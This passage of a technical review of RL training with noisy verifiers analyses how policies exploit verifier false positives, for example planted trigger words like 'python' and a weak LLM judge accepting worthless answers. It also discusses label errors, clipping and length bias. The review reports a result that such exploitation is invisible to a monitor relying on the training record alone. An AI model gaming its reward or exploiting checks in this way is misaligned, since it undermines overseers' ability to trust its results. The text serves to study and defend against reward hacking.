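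In this example the policy collapses because answers with the trigger are always wrong. If they were right 30 percent of the time, the verifier would still accept them all and the trigger would spread just as fast, but its conditional advantage would be positive. The success rate would rise from 20 to 30 percent and then plateau, because every rollout would earn the same reward.

Real policies also get better at the task while the trigger spreads. When ordinary attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, the factor 1 − a has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, and the trigger spreads at an eighth of the speed. The example also leaves out that rewarding right answers makes the trigger less common if right answers seldom contain it. A rare trigger can therefore fail to become common before the policy learns the task, as happened with "let me verify".

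The race also explains why the "python" rule did less harm when Egashira and colleagues made it less reliable. When it accepted only 80 percent of wrong answers containing the word, the policies no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's success rate began to fall but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policies did not exploit the rule, and training was close to ideal. Once ordinary attempts succeed more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the harmless result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on the clean reward and not on how often the verifier accepts the trigger.

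### Why J measured before training misses the danger

Before training, the verifier in the example has a J of 0.99 and an accuracy of 99 percent, which is excellent by most standards. Both figures apply only to the policy's initial answers. As training changes those answers, the verifier's false positive rate rises from 0.01 to 0.92, even though its rule stays the same.

Measuring J again during training would help less than one might expect. J is still 0.88 at step 117, but 16 steps later half of all rollouts contain the trigger. J stays positive to the end, which would guarantee improvement if the errors were random. But J compares right answers with the average wrong answer, so it can be positive even when the verifier always accepts a certain group of wrong answers. These answers earn more on average than ordinary attempts, as long as some ordinary attempts fail.

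Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of the missing theory for such errors. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, and training with exact gradients. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and z the log-odds of q. For accepted wrong answers, right answers and rejected answers, let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in weight space that raise the log-probability of each group fastest. Then

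dz/dt = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|²]

The last term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. As accepted errors become more common, they contribute more to each update, which can make them more common still. The first term is positive if the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. If it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks.

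In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, the success rate depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. It rose when that share was 10 percent, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell throughout at 50 percent. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. This error was easy to exploit because the prompts contained a wrong answer with the right ending, and the model had already practised copying it.

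Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot detect this exploitation from the training record alone. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be the same if every accepted answer were right. Distinguishing success from exploitation requires outside information about correctness, such as occasional checks by a trusted verifier.

Error rates also drift when nobody has tampered with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge graded medical answers, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. A strong judge showed no such trend. In a run that used the policy's own majority answers as the answer key, reward accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

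### A judge whose errors the policy found unaided

The planted keywords don't show whether a policy would find a real judge's weaknesses without help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, it often did. The researchers trained a policy on competition mathematics ten times, each with a different random seed, using a language model's yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Five runs collapsed. In most of these, within about 170 steps, the policy stopped attempting the problems and settled on worthless answers that the judge accepted.

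Chance may explain why the other five runs did not learn to trigger the judge's errors. If a trigger appears in one of 10,000 rollouts, a run with 256 rollouts per step will produce it about once in 39 steps, so whether the policy learns it can depend on a few early samples. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Even so, policies do not exploit every natural false positive. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs, and in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this inflated the training reward. It did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The likely reason is that each gap in the tests is specific to one exercise, so the policy cannot learn a general way to exploit them.

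## Why do some studies find noise harmless and others destructive?

Leaky MBPP tests did no visible damage in training, and randomly flipping rewards often lowered scores by only a few points. Yet Zhu and Kang (2026) concluded in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that current training methods cannot make up for wrong labels. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in error type, share of wrong labels, training length, models, and benchmarks.

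### The case for robustness

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported surprising evidence that noise does little harm. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500. It gained 29.1 points in 300 steps with true rewards, and still gained 21.4 points when a coin flip decided each reward. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding any boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

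Coin-flip rewards have a J of zero, so the theory of random errors predicts aimless drift. But Shao and colleagues found that accuracy improved at other random reward rates too. It eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether they rewarded 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent of answers.

Llama and OLMo2 models, however, mostly stagnated or got worse with these rewards. Coin-flip rewards and wrong labels each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

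### Why would a coin flip help?

One explanation is that training reinforced a useful behavior Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had, writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers included code, although nothing ran it. The model was right in 60.9 percent of these answers and 28.0 percent of the others. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. Making the original model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points, about 70 percent of the gain from coin-flip rewards.

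The value of such a habit depends on the model and the task. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, rewarding the word "python" destroyed the policy, but when Shao and colleagues rewarded the same word, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved.

This account does not explain why a reward that ignores the answer should make code more common, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping. Without clipping, the average update would be zero. But GRPO often makes several updates with the same rollouts, and token probabilities change from one update to the next. Once a token's probability has risen above the clipping limit, positive advantages stop affecting it while negative ones still do, so further updates push it back down on average.

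This limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 2 percent reaches the limit at 2.4 percent. A token at 85 percent would have a limit of 102 percent, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore favours what the policy already does most often. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, coin-flip rewards reliably helped only with clipping, although some runs without it also improved by chance.

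Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But that calculation compares only absolute sizes, and a small bias in a constant direction can add up over many updates while the unclipped part, whose direction is random, averages out. Their repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but both groups found training without clipping erratic, so a few runs cannot settle the question.

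Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Random rewards helped QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but did less for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped benefiting when they trained it on harder problems from past AIME competitions.

Their mathematical argument is weaker than these experiments. If n of G rollouts are right, coin flips cost the right answers a total advantage (before division by the standard deviation) of

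n(G − n)/G

on average. For 16 rollouts this is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are right. It also equals the whole advantage that right answers would have had with true rewards, so their expected advantage is zero however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

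### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards help Qwen recall test problems from its pretraining data. Given only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6 percent. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent and correctly answered 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems and correctly answered 2 percent.

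They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. True rewards steadily improved it, random coin-flip rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined it. This agrees with the theory for a J of 1, 0 and −1. However, the comparison doesn't isolate memorisation, because long arithmetic isn't just newer than MATH-500 but also a different kind of task. For example, a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for arithmetic.

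Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from adapting to the prompt format rather than from getting better at mathematics. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower with the official chat template, which wraps each question in a fixed format, than without it. Training with the template largely restored the score that the untrained model got without it.

Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because the distilled Llama improved more than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test. But they acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their results show that contamination is not enough to produce a gain, but they don't rule out that it is necessary.

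*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account by tracing the change to particular layers of Qwen2.5 and interpreting it as a switch from reasoning to recall. However, the paper assumes part of its conclusion, because it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

These explanations are compatible. The model can already write code, use the expected format and recall memorised solutions, and training may make any of these more common. Clipping is a plausible reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. The small gains on AIME 2025 suggest that the benefit on new problems is modest.

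### When "wrong" labels are right

Zhu and Kang challenge a different result, the 24.1-point gain from wrong labels. Their criticism doesn't affect the coin-flip result, which used no labels.

Shao and colleagues created the wrong labels by taking the model's most common answer to each problem and keeping the problems where it differed from the reference answer. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checker had marked an equivalent expression as different.

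They therefore had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, and compared each label with the list using a symbolic checker and then GPT-5 as a judge. After refining the judge's instructions, they inspected 100 cases and found no errors. This procedure removed 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower when trained on the cleaned set than when trained on true labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained one only at k = 1, and was up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts.

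In the original study, the model trained on wrong labels scored only 5.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on true labels. Some of the supposedly wrong labels were right, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies, but the training also differed. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times as high and made three passes through the data, or about 600 steps instead of 300.

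Zhu and Kang's evidence from natural errors does not depend on that comparison. They corrected a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a data set of plain-English questions that a model answers by writing database queries, and found errors in 372 (62 percent). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set than those trained on the corrected labels. This is strong evidence that label errors matter in practice, though 62 percent is a very high error rate and the models saw each question ten times.

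### Why a model's own mistakes are easy to reward

Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation loop. If a label is a mistake that the policy already makes often, the policy earns rewards easily, becomes more confident in the mistake and explores fewer alternatives. In their experiment, the average reward was 149 percent higher with wrong labels than with true ones, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, was 9 percent lower. The reward was high partly because Shao and colleagues had used the model's most common answer as each wrong label.

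Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 15 percent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the label is correct, the policy's average reward is 0.15. If the label is the common wrong answer instead, the average reward is 0.40. That wrong answer has a GRPO advantage of +1.22, while every other answer, including the right one, has an advantage of −0.82. As the wrong answer becomes more common, the average reward rises further.

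In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it cannot. An inactive label wastes the question because every rollout gets a reward of 0, while an active label reinforces a wrong answer.

In practice this is a matter of degree. With 16 rollouts, an answer the policy gives 40 percent of the time is almost certain to appear, while one it gives 0.1 percent of the time appears in only 1.6 percent of groups. Yang and colleagues created inactive labels from strings the model was unlikely to write, and active ones during training by picking a wrong answer the model had just produced.

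Even inactive labels can hurt performance. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 800 problems, averaged 44.5 percent on six mathematics benchmarks when 10 percent of the labels were inactive, 38.7 percent when 30 percent were, and 36.1 percent when half were. The first drop seems large for a loss of 160 of 720 usable problems, and chance may account for some of it.

One of Zhu and Kang's results is harder to explain. Using random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels should have had almost no effect, yet the policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. When a rollout matches such a label, it is probably the only rewarded one in its group and gets an advantage of +3.87, although its answer is almost certainly wrong. Shao and colleagues' random rewards were equally rare, at 0.1 percent, but they went to right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy rose. Zhu and Kang's higher learning rate may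 also have contributed to the collapse.

### Natural false positives in code tests

The MBPP result comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang fixed the main comparison and its criteria before training. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds for each of two test suites: the original, with about three tests per task, and a stricter one, with about 105. Zhang also used the stricter suite to score the trained models on 292 new tasks.

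The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on this loss. Two other models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

However, there was little improvement to lose, because even the better-tested models gained only about two points on average across the new tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. Real errors were also rarer than the stricter tests suggested. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones received 8.8 percent of the rewards, but only about half of these programs were really wrong, so confirmed errors made up about 4 percent of all rewards.

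Besides the steady rate of false positives, Zhang found other signs that the policy was not learning to exploit the tests. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the 55 wrong programs that passed through the most frequently exploited gap in the tests were all different. When a right program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one over the right one. But in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training favoured wrong code in those groups.

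### The same error rate can mean different things

The example of the common mistake shows how much the kind of error matters. The table gives ρ+, ρ− and J for that question under different kinds of error.

| Error on the question | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Answers with a positive expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | The right one |
| Every reward flipped | 1 | 1 | −1 | All wrong ones |
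| Coin-flip rewards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | None |
| Inactive wrong label | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Common mistake as the label | 0.47 | 1 | −0.47 | The common mistake |
| Test that also accepts the common mistake | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 | The right one and the common mistake |

A leaky test accepts some wrong answers but still rewards right ones, whereas a wrong label rejects right answers. This helps explain why Zhang found so little damage. Leaky tests can still do harm, because the policy can settle on a common wrong answer that the test accepts.

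A wrong label is a milder error than a flip because it rewards only one wrong answer instead of all of them. If half the questions have the common mistake as their label and the rest are clean, the average J is about 0.27, but if half have flipped rewards, it is zero. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies by contrasting random flips with labels that follow the model's own errors, but the measured losses at moderate error rates are similar. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of about 3 points on MATH-500 when half the labels were wrong, and Lv and colleagues a loss of 3.8 points in the peak score when 40 percent of questions had flipped rewards. The "destructive" losses of 8 to 10 points occurred when every label was wrong.

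Clean questions can partly compensate for wrong labels on others. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, because what the model learned from clean problems carried over. They derive a condition for this to continue. If f is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much an update on one problem helps on another, then

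γ(1 − f)G_c > f G_n

When every label is wrong, f is 1 and the condition cannot hold.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the mislabelled problems fell behind later in training. Random flips average out over a longer run, whereas a wrong label reinforces the same mistake on every pass, so a short run can make random flips look more harmful than they are and wrong labels look less harmful. Zhu and Kang make a related objection to Lv and colleagues' experiments, pointing out that a rule-based checker in normal use gives the same verdict each time.

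### How much depends on Qwen?

Gupta and Joshi found that almost all training studies used Qwen models. They warn that contamination threatens every result obtained with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is also affected, though less strongly. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 21.2 percent of the problems.

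The starting score can be just as misleading. Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 5 percent on MATH-500 in Lv and colleagues' experiments but 41.6 percent in Shao and colleagues' set-up. More than half of the rise that Lv and colleagues found under heavy noise may therefore reflect a prompt or answer format that poorly suited the untrained model.

The use of Qwen models cannot explain all of the disagreement, because studies that tested other models also disagree. Zhang found almost no loss with small DeepSeek and Llama models, while Zhu and Kang found large losses on BIRD with models that included GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. These experiments differ in the type and rate of error, the task, and the size of the models.

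*Spurious Rewards* recommends that experiments on Qwen include random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control, and that they also test other model families. A noisy reward that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 25 points on MATH-500 improves it by less than four points more than a random reward does.

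## How do noisy rewards change the length of answers?

Noisy rewards have no consistent effect on answer length. In some experiments answers became shorter, in others they grew until they reached the length limit, and in one their length changed in roughly the same way as with clean rewards. Several mechanisms could produce these changes, but few experiments have isolated any of them.

### Shorter answers

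Zhu and Kang's wrong-label experiments are the clearest case of shortening. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave answers 5.2 to 23.9 percent shorter after training on noisy labels than after training on true ones, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels rose. The effect was largest on AIME, where the average answer had 1,343 tokens after training on true labels and 932, or 31 percent fewer, after training with every label wrong. Even 10 percent wrong labels reduced the average by 76 tokens.

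Zhu and Kang found that noise lowered both length and accuracy, which they interpret as evidence that it discourages complex reasoning. Because they compared two trained models, their results don't show whether noise made answers shorter during training or kept them from growing. A simpler explanation may be that the reward favoured short answers directly. The wrong labels were the model's own most common wrong answers, so this would happen if the model usually reached them with short reasoning. Comparing the lengths of rollouts that matched a wrong label with those of other rollouts would test this.

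A more extreme case is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy that Lv and colleagues trained on open-ended questions. Its answers grew longer, then quickly shrank to a few tokens. The reward model never scored the reasoning itself. Lv and colleagues note that the same pattern appeared in an earlier project, in a model learning tasks beyond its ability, and they say the mechanism is poorly understood. Noise may not be the cause. Helpfulness has no error-free verifier, so there was no noise-free run for comparison.

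The bonus for reasoning phrases that prevented this collapse made the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers much longer at a weight of 0.1 but hardly changed their length at a weight of 1. Lv and colleagues chose 0.1 because of this difference, which they do not explain.

### Longer answers

When Lv and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics and rewarded only reasoning phrases, its answers grew too long. Accuracy eventually declined because the policy kept going back over its earlier steps until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. In one example, it found the right answer but kept reasoning and reached the limit before stating the answer in the required place.

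The reward's design makes this growth unsurprising. In the example code, each of the 40 phrases adds 0.025 to the reward only once, so a full reward requires all 40, and a longer answer has more room for them. A penalty for repeated 20-word sequences was meant to prevent padding, but the policy avoided the penalty by trying one new approach to the problem after another.

Some of the collapsing runs in which Egashira and colleagues rewarded three-word phrases also produced very long answers. A four-hour time limit ended 18 of the 51 runs before their planned 300 steps, in some cases because a collapsing policy wrote so much. The policy that ended up repeating its prompt gave long answers that contained no reasoning.

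### Similar lengths with and without noise

Plesner and colleagues tracked the median length of programming answers from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, with clean rewards and with 10 percent group flips. Answers became shorter in both cases, along similar curves. They caution that this does not prove that noise has no effect on length.

Their reward may explain the similarity. Early in training, many answers were long and repetitive and ran out of tokens before producing any code. The flips did not affect the penalty for a missing code block, so the policy had a reliable incentive to finish its answers even when the correctness rewards were noisy.

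### Why length says little about reasoning

The table sets the changes in length beside the changes in performance.

| Experiment | Reward | Answer length | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, maths | All labels wrong | 31% shorter on AIME than with true labels | Worse than with true labels |
| Lv and colleagues, open questions (3B) | Trained reward model | Rose, then fell to a few tokens | No effective reasoning |
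| Lv and colleagues, maths (7B) | Reasoning phrases only | Grew to the limit | Rose, then fell |
| Plesner and colleagues, code | 10% group flips | Fell, much as with clean rewards | Rose |
| Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic | Some harmful trigger phrases | Became very long | Collapsed |

Shorter answers came with worse results in mathematics in one experiment and with better programs in another. DeepSeek-AI had linked the increase in its model's answer length during training to improved reasoning, but Liu and colleagues noted that longer output does not imply better performance. A token count does not distinguish useful steps from repetition, padding or checks of a result that was already right. It also depends on whether the policy has learned to stop.

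Better measures would be accuracy among finished answers and the share of answers that the length limit cuts off. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither, so they cannot distinguish learning to program from learning to finish within the limit.

### How GRPO's division by length favours long wrong answers

One mechanism follows from the formula for GRPO. In its original form, the algorithm averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a token in an answer of length L has the weight

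advantage / L

If half the answers in a GRPO group of 16 are right, the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. The update then pushes down each token of a 200-token wrong answer with a weight of 0.005, and each token of a 2,000-token wrong answer with a weight of 0.0005. Long wrong answers therefore lose probability more slowly. Among right answers, short ones gain more per token. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GRPO encourages short right answers and long wrong ones.

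One study measured answer lengths during the training of Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target number. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew slightly longer. A simpler method that trained only on right answers kept both kinds at about the same length.

This shows that learning from wrong answers can lengthen them. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because the simpler method removed the wrong answers but kept the division. Right answers also grew slightly under GRPO, although the formula favours short ones. A cleaner test would keep the wrong answers and change only the division.

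### What a false negative does to a long right answer

If the verifier rejects one of the eight right answers in the group of 16, that answer's advantage drops from +1 to −0.88. The weight on each token changes from +0.0005 to −0.00044 if the answer has 2,000 tokens, and from +0.005 to −0.0044 if it has 200. Training discourages a right answer in both cases, but the push on each token is a tenth as strong for the long one. Dividing by length thus reduces the effect of false negatives on long right answers, just as it reduces the deserved penalties on long wrong answers.

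Random errors shrink the advantages of right and wrong answers by the same factor on average, whatever the length of the answer, so they create no new pressure on length. Dividing by length comes afterwards, so any preference for short right answers and long wrong ones weakens as much as the learning signal does. This calculation leaves out clipping and covers only the average update. It suggests that when noise changes length substantially, the cause is more likely to be errors that depend on the answer, or slower learning. For example, if clean training gradually lengthens answers, a run that learns more slowly will have shorter answers at the same step.

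### How Dr. GRPO removes the division

Dr. GRPO divides every answer's loss by the same constant, which Zhu and Kang set to the maximum length of 3,072 tokens, instead of by the answer's own length. It also doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so the two wrong answers in the example each have an advantage of −0.5, and each of their tokens has a weight of about −0.00016. The long answer's total weight is ten times the short one's because it has ten times as many tokens. This matches the ordinary policy gradient, in which an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

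The change also removes the protection that long correct answers had against false negatives. A false negative now penalizes each token of a 2,000-token derivation as much as each token of a 200-token one.

Division by length cannot explain the shortening that Zhu and Kang observed. Their standard GRPO runs averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives every token the same weight regardless of answer length. Their Dr. GRPO run with half the labels wrong also produced much shorter answers than clean training did. Plesner and colleagues did divide by the length of each answer, and their model's answers still became shorter. Other incentives can therefore outweigh the bias that dividing by length introduces.

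### Negative rewards under PPO

PPO can dilute the penalty for long wrong answers as GRPO does, provided that a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0 and the implementation averages the loss over each answer's tokens. Samineni and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis in which Fatemi and colleagues trace long answers to the optimisation itself.

Discounting can add to the effect. PPO has a discount factor, γ, which shrinks a reward with each token that comes before it. With a γ of 0.999, a final reward of −1 counts as −0.82 at the start of a 200-token answer but only −0.14 at the start of a 2,000-token one. Discounting therefore favors longer answers when the policy is likely to fail and shorter ones when it is likely to succeed, since a reward of +1 shrinks in the same way.

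Under this scheme, false negatives could turn an incentive for short answers into one for long answers, and false positives would have the opposite effect. Suppose a policy is right 60 percent of the time. Its average reward before discounting is +0.2, so it gains by writing less. If the verifier rejects 30 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, it rewards only 42 percent of answers. The average reward then falls to −0.16, and the policy gains by writing more.

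This is a prediction, not a measured result, and it depends on the reward values and the discount factor γ. With rewards of 0 and 1, discounting creates no incentive to prolong a failed answer, because a delayed 0 is still 0. Lv and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes discounting, so this mechanism cannot explain why their smaller policy's answers first grew and then collapsed.

### Answers that run into the limit

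Every training run has a maximum answer length, and an answer that reaches it usually gets a reward of 0 because it has no final result to check. If the reasoning would have led to the right answer, that 0 is a false negative. If half of the rollouts that would solve a problem need more tokens than the limit allows, the false negative rate ρ− for that problem is 0.5, even with a perfect answer checker.

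These errors are systematic because they affect only long answers. The policy can avoid them by writing less, much as the policies of Egashira and colleagues avoided a formula marker that reduced their rewards. Shorter answers do no harm if a shorter solution exists. If the problem needs a long derivation, the policy may learn to guess early, or it may learn nothing because every rollout earns 0.

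If an answer is cut off at the token limit and given a reward of 0, whether that 0 counts as noise depends on how many tokens users will allow. If they will run the model with the same limit, the 0 is accurate, because an unfinished answer is useless to them. If they will allow more tokens, training penalises reasoning that would have succeeded.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so answers cut off at the token limit give an especially weak signal per token. With an advantage of −1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, each token gets a weight of only −0.00024, the smallest in magnitude for any answer with that advantage. This limits the damage to sound but unfinished reasoning, but also makes the policy slower to unlearn endless repetition.

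One remedy is to leave cut-off answers out of the loss. Zhu and Kang did this in their runs with DAPO and a related method called TIS, but when half the labels were wrong, the answers were often even shorter than with GRPO. These runs are weak evidence about the remedy's effect, because both methods also penalised answers that came close to the length limit, which favours short answers whether or not the labels are right.

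### When the verifier rewards a particular length

Egashira and colleagues tested length as a trigger in their arithmetic task by making the verifier accept any answer whose length fell within a certain interval, even if the result was wrong. In most settings this only delayed learning, and the false positive rate stayed below 0.3. Wide intervals were easier to exploit, and with some of them the rate rose to about 0.5 and accuracy came closer to a plateau.

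Intervals around 300 tokens did the most damage. The average answer settled at about that length even with a perfect verifier, so the policy moved into the interval as it learned the task. A word such as "Certainly" was much easier to exploit, probably because the policy can produce it with a single choice, whereas the length of an answer depends on hundreds of choices.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

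The interval experiment rewarded one range of lengths, but trained reward models often score longer answers higher regardless of quality. A policy can exploit this simpler bias by writing more, without having to hit a target length.

The bias comes partly from the training data, because human raters tend to favour longer answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by separating test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer from those in which they preferred the shorter one. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the preferred answer first, before and after their correction, FiMi-RM.

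| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When the preferred answer was shorter, the ordinary Gemma model chose correctly less than half the time. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this because the preferred answer was longer in 58 percent of the pairs, so always picking the longer answer would be right 58 percent of the time.

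These are systematic errors. Turning the scores into binary rewards should limit the growth in length, since extra length adds no reward once an answer has passed the cut-off, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### Fitting the bias and removing it

FiMi-RM works in three stages. The first trains an ordinary reward model on pairs of answers, without correcting for length bias. The second trains a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. Its predictions capture the part of the score that length can account for. The third continues training the reward model on human preferences, with an added loss term that penalises any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the small network keeps up with any bias that remains.

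Earlier corrections for length bias were based on the assumption that the score rises by a fixed amount per token. Zhao and colleagues found that this holds only up to about 100 tokens, after which the score levels off and sometimes dips slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore penalise long answers for an increase they didn't get.

Zhao and colleagues used the corrected scores to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained language models on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without sampling new answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average answer shrank from 254 tokens under the ordinary reward model to 174. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the model before DPO, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent. With Gemma2-9B, the average answer shrank from 267 to 189 tokens and the adjusted win rate rose from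 57.4 to 59.5 percent.

The corrected reward model also did better at choosing the best of eight sampled answers. With Qwen, the adjusted win rate rose from 68.3 to 72.6 percent and the chosen answers shrank from 148 to 125 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues did not try PPO or GRPO, because of the computation and tuning that PPO requires. So neither of their tests lets a policy search for new weaknesses over hundreds of steps. The gains show that the corrected scores rank existing answers better, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning might still find some other feature that raises its score.

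### Teaching the difference with rewritten answers

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) changes the training data instead of the loss. Its method, counterfactual data augmentation, rewrites answers to change either their length or their content while keeping the other roughly the same.

Suppose a reward model rates a 300-token answer A above a 120-token answer B. The method rewrites A in about 120 tokens with the same meaning and repeats the comparison. If B is now rated higher, length probably decided the first comparison. The method makes several such comparisons with rewritten versions of A and B, and treats the pair as biased if the rating order reverses in more than half of them. It then adds the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B labeled as the better answer.

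A second set of rewrites keeps the length but makes the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information. The reward model learns to prefer the original, and it cannot use length to tell the two versions apart because they are about equally long. Kim and colleagues report that training on both kinds of pairs reduced the length bias and made the policy's answers more concise.

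The method depends on good rewrites. A shortened answer may lose a useful explanation, and the reversed preference would then reflect worse content rather than bias. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to filter out rewrites that change the meaning, but its mistakes would become new label errors. They also assume that the reward model judges content properly once the lengths match, although that same model's preference becomes the new label.

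FiMi-RM is designed to remove all correlation between length and score, but people sometimes ask for detailed answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation may not be zero. If it isn't, their correction would penalise some answers that are longer for good reason.

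## Can the reward be corrected when its error rates are known?

The reward can be corrected on average, using a simple formula that turns each noisy reward into a number whose expected value equals the clean reward. This restores the average size of the update but not its reliability. When one pair of error rates covers all prompts, the formula has nearly the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty.

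### Deriving the unbiased reward

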